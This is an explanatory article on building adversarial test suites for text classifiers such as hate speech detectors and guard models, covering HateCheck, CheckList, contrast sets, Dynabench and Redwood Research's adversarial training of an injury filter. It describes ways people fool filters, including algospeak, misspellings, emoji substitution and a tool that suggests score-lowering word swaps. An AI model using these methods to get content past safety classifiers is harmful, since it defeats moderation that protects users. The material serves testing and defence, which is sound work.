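# Adversarial Test Suites for Classifiers on Rare and Malicious Inputs

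## Why do ordinary tests miss rare and malicious inputs?

An adversarial test suite is a collection of inputs that testers choose because a classifier is likely to get them wrong. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, a hate speech detector sorts comments into hateful and not hateful, and a guard model screens a language model's prompts and outputs for harmful content. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average performance on data that resemble its training data. Adversarial test suites supplement this practice because a classifier can do well on average and still fail on every input of a rare kind, or on inputs that someone crafted to fool it.

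### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and use a threshold to turn it into a decision. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. The filter marks both as spam at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first at 0.95.

If spam is the positive class, each decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is spam that the filter flags, and a false negative (FN) is spam that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a legitimate email that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a legitimate email that it leaves alone. Two error rates follow:

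false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so setting it involves choosing which error to tolerate. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not distinguish between the two errors. Researchers also report precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, and recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

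To estimate these numbers, developers keep some labelled examples out of training and run the finished classifier on them. This held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same input distribution, meaning that each kind of input appears about as often in both. The test can show whether the classifier works on new examples from that source or has only memorised the old ones. It gives much weaker evidence about settings with a different mix of inputs.

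### How an average absorbs a rare failure

Overall accuracy is an average over the different kinds of input, weighted by each kind's share of the test set. If a kind makes up a share *p* of the test set and the classifier gets a fraction *a* of that kind right, it contributes *p* × *a* to accuracy. When *p* is small, accuracy can stay high even if the classifier gets every input of that kind wrong.

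Suppose a service tests its hate speech detector on 10,000 comments that mirror its traffic, and 0.1% of that traffic is hate phrased as a compliment. The test set then contains about 10 such comments. If the detector gets all 10 wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 96.1% to 96.0%. Few developers would look into a difference that small. But if the service handles 10 million comments a day, the same failure produces 10,000 errors daily.

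Looking only at the false negative rate helps somewhat, because hateful comments are scarce. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day on Twitter, and on average 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 comments would contain 70 hateful ones, and missing 10 of them would add 14 percentage points to the false negative rate, which somebody would probably notice. But a kind of hate that makes up 1% of hateful comments would appear less than once per test set on average, and about half of such test sets would contain no examples of it.

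Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) criticise this style of testing more generally in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. It weights all examples equally, so common inputs dominate the result. If people appear in only a few test images, a model's errors on images of people barely affect its score. Such testing also weights all failures equally. Mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, and a self-driving car's failure to recognise a can in the road counts the same as its failure to recognise a pedestrian. They point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

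The expected harm from a classifier is the sum, over kinds of input, of *p* × *e* × *c*, where *p* is how often the kind occurs in use, *e* is the error rate on it and *c* is how much harm an error does. Accuracy sets every *c* to 1 and takes every *p* from the test set. This matters little for many rare inputs, because errors on them are harmless, but it is misleading when *c* is large or *p* can change. Malicious inputs can change *p* because a spammer who finds a wording that gets through will probably send it again, so a kind of message that made up 0.1% of last month's traffic may make up a larger share next month.

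Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used other data (some did both). Accuracy was among the most common measures, appearing in 76 papers, and F1 or a close equivalent appeared in 74. Neither measure distinguishes false positives from false negatives. Only 31 papers reported statistical significance, and only 26 gave error bars. Few papers reported results for separate subsets of the data, and none analysed fairness.

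Hutchinson and colleagues trace the habit to several assumptions. One, which they call input myopia, is that once the model has made its prediction, the evaluator can forget the input and keep only the prediction and the correct label. The evaluator then can't tell which kinds of comment the detector missed. Another is that all wrong predictions are equally bad, and a third is that accuracy on the test data matches accuracy in use. Together, these assumptions make a single accuracy figure look like a judgement of whether the model is fit for a job. Hutchinson and colleagues do not call the research papers mistaken on their own terms, since someone comparing two learning algorithms has good reason to hold the distribution fixed. The problem arises when a developer uses the same test to decide whether to deploy a model. The study sampled conference papers, so it is not direct evidence of how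 companies test their products.

### Why the test data lack a kind of input

A kind of input can be missing from the test data because it is rare, because the people who gathered the data filtered it out, or because nobody had invented it yet. A larger test set helps in the first case but may not help in the other two.

Some inputs are rare by nature. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one message of the first kind and five of the second. Finding more is hard, and OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that frequency,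 a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise roughly 100 false alarms for each real case.

Testers who know what they are looking for can write or collect as many examples as they need. OpenAI built sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, choosing ones likely to draw a bad reply. These sets test a chat model's answers rather than a classifier's decisions, but the sampling problem and the drawback of this solution are the same. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

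Other inputs are present in the traffic but are lost during collection. Because hate speech is scarce, researchers have often saved money by annotating only posts that contain a word from a list of known hate words. Such a dataset contains no hate speech without those words, however large it grows. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) instead trained five kinds of model on five earlier datasets, ran them over a large random sample of tweets, and annotated a random selection of the tweets that any model scored above a threshold. About 14% of the annotated tweets were hateful, and for every 100 hateful tweets with a listed word there were about 15 without one.

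They then trained and tested classifiers on the new data. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, reached an F1 of 47.8% on hateful tweets with listed words and 26.7% on those without. The underlying counts show the dilution effect in real data:

| Test tweets | Hateful tweets that BERT caught | Accuracy on all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| With a listed hate word | 65 of 119 | 78% |
| Without a listed hate word | 4 of 15 | 93% |

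BERT was more accurate on the tweets where it missed most of the hate, because nearly all of those tweets were harmless. Even a deliberate search left only fifteen hateful posts, which is very few for estimating a rate. The method also relies on the older datasets, so the pooling models have some of the same gaps.

To recover inputs lost in collection, testers have to go back to the source and sample it differently, as Tonneau and colleagues did with their single day of tweets. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, for a range of public detectors. It averaged 40% on existing academic datasets, 9.4% on the random sample, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of hand-written tests for hate speech detectors. Part of the gap reflects the mix of items and not how hard they are, because a detector that assigned scores at random would get an average precision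 roughly equal to the share of hateful items, which is under 1% in the random sample and well over half in HateCheck. The rest has causes that a word list or a borrowed dataset would not reveal. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample, about a third were offensive without being hateful. The targets also differed, with political groups drawing up to two thirds of the hate in the German sample, while academic datasets emphasise other groups.

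Ordinary tests also miss inputs that did not exist when the developers gathered their data. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes algospeak, the vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for kill, "seggs" for sex, and "Opposite of Love" for hate. No sample of older posts, however large or careful, contains a word coined last week. Even after the word spreads, developers who collect posts by searching for known terms will miss it.

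The size of the effect is clearest in malware detection, where attackers keep producing new programs and researchers can date them. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known detector called Drebin using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. When the apps from all years were mixed and split at random, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.85. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years, its F1 was 0.47. A neural network using the same features dropped from 0.84 to 0.36. The scores fell because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split tends to put at least one member of each family into the training data, but a detector in use regularly encounters families that were not in its training data. Some of the drop also comes from ordinary change in Android and its apps, which the experiment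 does not separate from the attackers' work.

Kan and colleagues turn this into rules for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item. The harmless and malicious items in each test period must come from the same stretch of time, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the wild. Breaking the last rule can greatly change the score even when the detector stays the same. For a version of Drebin trained mostly on malware, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.80 when the researchers raised the share of malware in the test set from 10% to 90%.

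*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from successive years. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, but F1 also falls when positives become scarcer. Judging from the scores of a small model that flagged almost nothing, about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with only about 30% of the 2022 posts. Allowing for that change, GPT-4o caught roughly 80% of the hateful posts in both years while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, so its performance did decline, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

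Their other experiment, which is easier to interpret, used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word of the first with a newly coined term of the same meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Most people who coin words are not trying to evade a moderator, but those who are can keep trying new ones until one works. A model's rank on older, fixed benchmarks did not reliably predict its rank in either experiment.

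For inputs like these, a time-ordered test shows how quickly a classifier's performance has declined in the past, but it cannot include evasions that attackers have not yet used. To find those, testers have to attack the classifier themselves and keep doing so after release.

### Testing as an opponent would

Imitating an attacker is an old method in computer security, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a procedure for auditing AI systems inside a company. The paper defines adversarial testing as imitating an attacker trying to break into a system, or pushing the system to its limits until it behaves erratically, to find "very-low probability but high-severity failures". Testers give the model tailored inputs and check whether the outputs are undesirable. They base the inputs on a list, made beforehand, of ways the system could fail and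 how much harm each failure would do, a technique taken from safety engineering. Testers therefore consider severity, which accuracy does not measure, when they decide what to try.

In machine learning, "adversarial" often has a narrower meaning, which is changing the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify it. Raji and colleagues distinguish their method from that one, though they regard the two as complementary. Their tailored inputs can be quite ordinary. A smile detector, for example, could be tested with an unaltered photograph of someone whose smile looks unlike those in the training data. This wider sense suits text classifiers well, since a comment has no pixels to change and a person who wants to get past a filter usually rewrites the sentence.

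In Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, developers design a standard test set to reflect what the product will encounter, but for an adversarial one they select data that could draw out a problematic output, including edge cases and examples from outside the usual distribution. The guide separates explicitly adversarial queries, which contain prohibited language or try to trick the model, from implicitly adversarial ones, which look innocent but touch on a sensitive subject. It recommends creative phrasing and implicit queries because existing safety features will probably catch the most toxic wording.

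Choosing inputs in this way gives up the held-out test's ability to estimate how often the classifier will fail on real traffic. Raji and colleagues call their method "non-statistical", which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion to judge how likely a failure is from how often it occurs during adversarial testing. If testers pick 200 comments because they expect trouble and the classifier fails on 60, the 30% failure rate depends on their selection as much as on the classifier. It can't be used by itself to estimate how many of tomorrow's 10 million comments the classifier will get wrong. That estimate requires more information about the traffic, and a great deal more if the failures are very rare.

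## How is a targeted test suite written by hand?

To write a test suite by hand, testers list the behaviours that the classifier should show, write cases for each one, use templates to generate more, and ask other people to check the labels. The method comes from behavioural, or black-box, testing in software engineering, where testers give a program inputs and compare its outputs with its specification, without looking at the code. It requires no access to the training data or the model's internals, so an outsider can test a commercial service and run the same cases on its competitors.

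### Choosing behaviours with CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into CheckList, a procedure for testing language models. Testers draw a grid whose rows are capabilities the task depends on, such as understanding negation, tolerating typos or following the order of events. CheckList comes with ten suggested capabilities, and testers add any others their task needs. The columns are three types of test, and testers try to write tests for every cell that makes sense.

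A minimum functionality test is a group of simple cases with known labels that all check one behaviour. In sentiment analysis, where the classifier decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, one such test contains sentences like "The food is not poor", which the classifier should label positive or neutral. An invariance test makes a label-preserving change to a text and checks that the decision stays the same. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline, for instance, should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to the end of a tweet should not make its score more positive.

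In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
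| A different place name leaves the decision unchanged | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| An added insult does not make the text more positive | Directional expectation | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, because the tester only compares two outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore use real, unlabelled tweets. They recorded a failure only when the score moved by more than 0.1, to avoid counting trivial changes. But a classifier that labelled every text neutral would pass all of these tests, so testers also need cases with known answers.

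The same study shows that a held-out test can fail to reveal a missing capability even when it contains relevant examples. The researchers trained BERT on film reviews, and it correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out sentences containing a negation. But it failed 84.8% of the hand-written cases in which the negation came at the end, like the sentence about the plane. The hand-written cases remove the other clues found in film reviews, which are probably enough for a model to often get the sentiment right without working out what the "not" applies to.

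Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the procedure helps people find faults. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had benchmarks for problems such as negation and added examples whenever customers reported errors. During the five hours, it thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many faults it had not known about. This evidence comes from one team, at a company that also employed the study's lead author.

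In one experiment, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of capabilities to test, and six received those descriptions and a tool for making templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | With capabilities | With capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
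| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40, but the number of serious faults rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of six. The unaided testers covered only about three capabilities each, compared with more than seven in the other groups. Participants rated the severity of the faults themselves, although a new participant who rated them again reached nearly the same totals.

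### Multiplying cases with templates

A template is a sentence with slots. Ribeiro and colleagues generalised "I didn't love the food" into a template with one slot for the negation, one for a positive verb and one for the thing described. A program fills the slots with every combination of words from the tester's lists, so four negations, five verbs and ten nouns give 200 sentences. To help testers fill the lists, CheckList can use a language model to complete "I really ___ the flight". The model produces words like "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts by sentiment.

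Varying the words can expose failures that a single example would miss, such as when a classifier handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I". It can also make a suite look more thorough than it is. The 200 sentences share one grammatical structure, so a classifier may pass or fail nearly all of them depending on whether it handles that structure. Either result is weak evidence of how it handles other ways of saying the same thing.

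Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much a template's wording affects the bias it measures. They took templates from earlier studies of bias and rewrote them by hand without changing the substance, for example from "is a" to "can be described as a". In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewritten templates led to a different conclusion about whether the model treated men and women differently. For toxicity detection, they started with five templates that produced about 76,000 cases, 72,000 of them from a single template. They calculated the gap between each identity term's false negative rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total rose from 1.22 with the original wording to 2.77 with the new wording.

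These experiments measured differences between groups of people, and the effect on an ordinary failure rate may be smaller. Still, testers have good reason to report the number of templates as well as the number of cases, and to write new sentences before filling more slots.

### Small edits that change the correct answer

A test writer can fill a fixed sentence template with different words, or can take an item from an existing test set and edit it just enough to change its correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the original item and its edited versions a contrast set. In one example, the original caption correctly states that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of the accompanying photographs. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the caption false.

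Let *x* be the original input, with correct label *y*, and let *d* measure the distance between inputs. A contrast set is a sample of inputs *x′* for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) is below some small limit. Each *x′* has its own correct label *y′*, usually different from *y*. A classifier is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly. In practice nobody computes *d* for sentences, and Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge which edits are small but meaningful.

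The edits are small so that the new item keeps any accidental clues the old one had. Suppose most comments mentioning immigrants in a dataset are hateful. A detector could do well on the held-out test by flagging the word "immigrants", because the test data contain the same pattern. If a tester changes "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants", the word remains but the correct label changes, so a detector that relies on the word mislabels the new comment.

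In a contrast set, the edit changes the correct label, and a model fails if it keeps its old decision. This is the reverse of the adversarial examples familiar from image recognition, where the attacker preserves the correct label and the model wrongly changes its decision. Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at a model's outputs while they work, since the editors would drift towards that model's quirks. Researchers can then use the resulting cases to compare different models, including later ones.

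The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews. On the task with captions and photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers asked colleagues who had not written them to answer samples from four datasets. The colleagues scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points, so part of a model's drop can come from harder questions.

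BERT got both the original and the edited review right in 77.8% of pairs, close to the 79% expected from two independent tests with accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2%. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found the same pattern when they used four recent large language models as classifiers. On pairs of film reviews and pairs of hate speech cases, the share of pairs with two correct answers was always within 0.8 percentage points of the share expected under independence. Measuring consistency therefore adds little information beyond the separate accuracies, at least for pairs like these.

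Contrast sets can also test rare inputs. Gardner and colleagues edited sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" so that "with" introduced the manner of demanding, as in "with great urgency". A grammatical parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both the original and the edited version right only 17.3% of the time. A combination like "demanded talks with" is so uncommon that an ordinary test set might never include both readings.

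Most edits took one to three minutes each, though the parsing examples took about 15. At one to three minutes each, 1,000 cases take 17 to 50 hours, which is little work compared with building a new dataset. But editors can cover only a few of the possible inputs near each original, so a model that passes may still fail on the others.

### HateCheck, from interviews to labelled cases

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) combines all of these techniques in a test suite for English-language hate speech detectors, which other researchers have since used widely. Because the labels depend on what counts as hate speech, the paper first defines it as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation.

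To decide which behaviours to test, they read earlier research on the errors of such detectors and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations. Most of these organisations monitor and report online hate. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate themselves. The interviewers asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal one would do.

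The interviews revealed problems that error analysis alone might have missed. The most common concern was that systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful statement to object to it. One interviewee said that people try to avoid legal trouble by phrasing threats as general recommendations ("We should get rid of them") or as opinions that start with "I think that". Each of these became a separate functional test, meaning a group of cases that checks one specified behaviour.

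The interviews and the literature produced 59 candidate behaviours, and the researchers kept 29. Eighteen are ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 are harmless uses of similar language. The researchers tried to test one thing at a time, so they tested slurs and ordinary profanity in separate cases. This gives testers a better idea of why a detector fails.

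The lead author wrote most of the cases in about three weeks, and two co-authors reviewed them. The cases average about nine words. Of the 3,901 cases, 3,495 came from 460 templates and the rest were individual sentences. The templates have slots for slurs or for the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For example, the test for dehumanising hate has 140 cases, made by repeating 20 sentences for each of the seven groups, so one badly chosen sentence can move a detector's score on that test by five percentage points.

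Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five judging each case. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 68% of HateCheck's cases were hateful, so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 57% of the time. Its kappa of 0.93 implies that two annotators agreed on roughly 97% of cases.

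For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others from the same templates, so that the seven groups would still have the same tests. This removed 173 cases and left 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 harmless. For reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, the researchers also asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the sentences were realistic.

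### Why each harmless case resembles a hateful one

A detector that flagged everything would get every hateful case in HateCheck right, and because hateful cases are the majority, it would score 68.8% on the whole suite. A slightly better detector could flag every sentence with a slur or a violent verb in it. To catch such shortcuts, Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless case as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as they could. These pairs of functional tests show the idea, with the accuracy of Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that many publishers used to moderate comments:

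| Hateful test | Perspective | Harmless contrast | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity aimed at a group | 100% | Profanity aimed at nobody ("what a day") | 98.0% |
| "[Group] are scum" | 98.6% | The same phrase, quoted in order to condemn it | 15.6% |
| Threats phrased as recommendations | 100% | "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% |
| Slurs used as insults | 66.0% | Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |

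Perspective scored extremely well on the hateful cases, apart from some trouble with slurs, but the contrasting non-hateful cases support only its result for profanity. It could tell an attack that contained swearing from an innocent outburst. It could not reliably tell a threat from a sentence rejecting violence, so its perfect score on threats mostly reflects a tendency to flag any sentence that mentions both a group and death.

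The deliberate misspellings use the opposite kind of pairing, in which the correct label stays the same. They repeat hateful sentences with swapped letters, missing spaces or numbers in place of letters. Perspective caught 98.6% of plain expressions of strong hatred but only 68.2% of cases that replaced letters with numbers. The comparison is approximate because the misspelled cases are based on sentences from several other tests.

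### What the first detectors got wrong

Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors between December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT models they had trained themselves, one on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were Perspective and Two Hat's commercial moderation service, SiftNinja. The table gives accuracy on some of the functional tests and on the whole suite.

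| Cases | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hateful words with added spaces | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (harmless) | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate (harmless) | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
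| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Neutral mentions of a group (harmless) | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All cases | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Both BERT models were about 92% accurate on held-out tweets, but only 5% to 6% of those tweets were hateful, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been more accurate. On HateCheck, both models did worse than a detector that flags everything. The functional tests showed the problem much more precisely. The first BERT model flagged about four in five neutral sentences that merely named a group, such as "I live with two Muslims".

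SiftNinja scored high on negated hate and neutral mentions because it flagged very little, catching 9% of the hateful cases. A tester who had written only the harmless cases would have ranked it first.

A model's overall score on a functional test can hide failures on particular words. The 81 cases with reclaimed slurs use five different words, and SiftNinja got every case right for one of them and every case wrong for the other four. The first BERT model got 89.5% right for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, while the second BERT model and Perspective got none. Röttger and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because the two BERT models have the same architecture but make different errors, though black-box tests can't confirm this. The templates also allow comparisons between target groups, and the first BERT model made about twice as many errors on cases about women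 as on those about other groups.

These numbers describe a version of Perspective that is no longer available. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but the version that Röttger and colleagues tested was gone much earlier, since Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers or a public list of changes. Such updates can change results, so a result for a commercial service should include the date of the test. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rescored one set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

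Newer models do far better on the same cases. Perspective's accuracy, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, is about 69%, while the four language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 scored between 95.3% and 96.6%. One of the four still had difficulty with counter-speech that quotes hate. It misclassified 27 of the 173 cases, compared with 146 for Perspective. Its explanations noted the quotation but still described the quoted words as objectionable.

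### What the demand for clear labels leaves out

Röttger and colleagues used two criteria to cut 59 behaviours to 29. The first, a practical one, was that each case had to be a single piece of English text, like the inputs of most detectors at the time. That excluded images, other languages and anything whose meaning depends on the surrounding conversation. For example, "They should all go home" may be hateful in a thread about refugees but harmless in one about tired nurses.

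The second criterion was that each case must have one clearly correct label, because a functional test counts every disagreement with the label as the classifier's error. If reasonable people disagree about the label, a "failure" may only mean that the classifier gave the label some of them would give. The suite therefore excluded humour. The literature describes hateful jokes as an important challenge for detectors, but whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values, and one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing".

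The resulting suite covers the clear cases and leaves out many that moderators argue about. The larger of the two tweet datasets that Röttger and colleagues used for training gives some idea of how common disputes are in real data. At least four of five annotators agreed on only 55.9% of those tweets, compared with 99.4% of the original HateCheck cases. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the tweets had four possible labels and HateCheck has two. HateCheck's annotators had also practised on 100 cases and received individual feedback. Their agreement shows that people who have learned the definition can apply it consistently to these sentences, but it is weaker evidence that people in general would label the sentences the same way.

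Definitions of hate speech differ. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 from research, platform rules and other sources and broke them into 14 elements, many of which appear in only some of the definitions. HateCheck uses "protected groups" to define hate speech. The taxonomy paper advises against this because the list of such groups varies with law and culture. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a later suite for Southeast Asian languages, keeps HateCheck's definition, but local experts consulted each country's legislation to propose the groups.

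A suite's definition of hate speech can decide whether a classifier passes. All four of Wang and Song's models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 HateCheck cases. In 24 of them, the text abuses an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these cases as not hate speech, but the models classified them as hateful. A forum that bans all personal abuse might prefer the models' answer, so its testers would need to relabel those cases before using the suite.

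A written policy can also let testers include some of the excluded behaviours. If a platform has a specific rule about jokes, its testers can label jokes by that rule and check whether the classifier follows it. They can include the preceding messages in each case if the classifier accepts them as input, but Perspective, for example, was not designed to.

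## How do people and language models produce new failing inputs?

A hand-written suite checks the behaviours its writers anticipated. To find other failures, people can write an input, look at the classifier's answer, and reword the input until the classifier gets it wrong. A language model can suggest variations or do most of the writing. In either case, somebody has to confirm that the classifier made the mistake, not the writer.

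### Writing against a live classifier

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a website for collecting inputs in this way. In its hate speech task, for instance, a writer enters a hateful comment that might pass as harmless, and the site immediately shows the classifier's decision and score. If the classifier catches the comment, the writer can reword it and try again. If the comment gets through, other people check its label. After several thousand entries, the developers retrain the classifier on them and start a new round against the improved version. The site's main measure is:

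validated model error rate = errors that other people confirm / all entries

On the first four tasks, this rate ranged from 33% to 44%. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models that scored over 90% on the standard tests for this task were right on at most half of the entries from the second and third rounds.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran the hate speech task. They trained a detector on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets, then trained 20 people to fool it and paid them £16 an hour. Between rounds, they changed the instructions as well as the detector:

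| Round | What the writers worked from | Entries | Share that fooled the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | A list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts, substantially changed | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with an assigned target group | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The drop is an imprecise measure of the detector's improvement. From the second round on, writers produced half of the entries by making small edits that reversed the correct label of another entry, without seeing the detector's answers. The published rates appear to include these entries, which may account for part of the fall after round one. But the writers also became more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. Testing the original and round-four detectors on the same entries avoids these problems. On test entries from round four, the original detector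 had an average F1 of 0.61 and the round-four detector had 0.76, even though the writers had been trying to fool the latter.

The detector caught explicit hate more easily than implicit hate. It was fooled by 18% of threats, compared with 46% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the last. However, HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses used in round two resembled the behaviours it covers.

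A follow-up project showed how much such a result depends on which kinds of entries people write. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started with a detector trained on all four rounds and required every new entry to contain an emoji. Writers could, for example, replace a threatening verb or the name of a group with an emoji. The share of entries that fooled the detector rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, higher than in the first round of the earlier project. It fell by 24 points after the researchers retrained the detector on the new entries, and by only 1 point after another round.

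Kirk and colleagues had also written a separate suite of 3,930 emoji cases. The detector's accuracy on it rose from 78% to 88% after the first retraining, which used only about 2,000 new examples, and then levelled off. The detector still made many errors on the writers' own emoji entries, where its F1 levelled off at about 0.76. Kirk and colleagues warn that writers can run out of ideas and start entering simple or unrealistic sentences, so a stable error rate may reflect weaker entries as well as a better detector.

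### Attackers' time as a measure

When a classifier rarely misses, an ordinary test set yields too few errors to compare versions. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore measured how long paid attackers needed to find a miss. The researchers' task was a harmless stand-in for systems in which one failure could be catastrophic. A language model adds a sentence to a story, and a classifier has to block any sentence that introduces an injury to a character.

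The researchers set the threshold very low, blocking any sentence that scored above about 0.002. The classifier then also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage in a story generator, which can generate another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Rejecting a quarter of users' harmless comments would be a bigger problem for a moderation service.

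The researchers then retrained the classifier on examples from three kinds of attack. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. Finally, contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most.

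| | Original classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss, unaided | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
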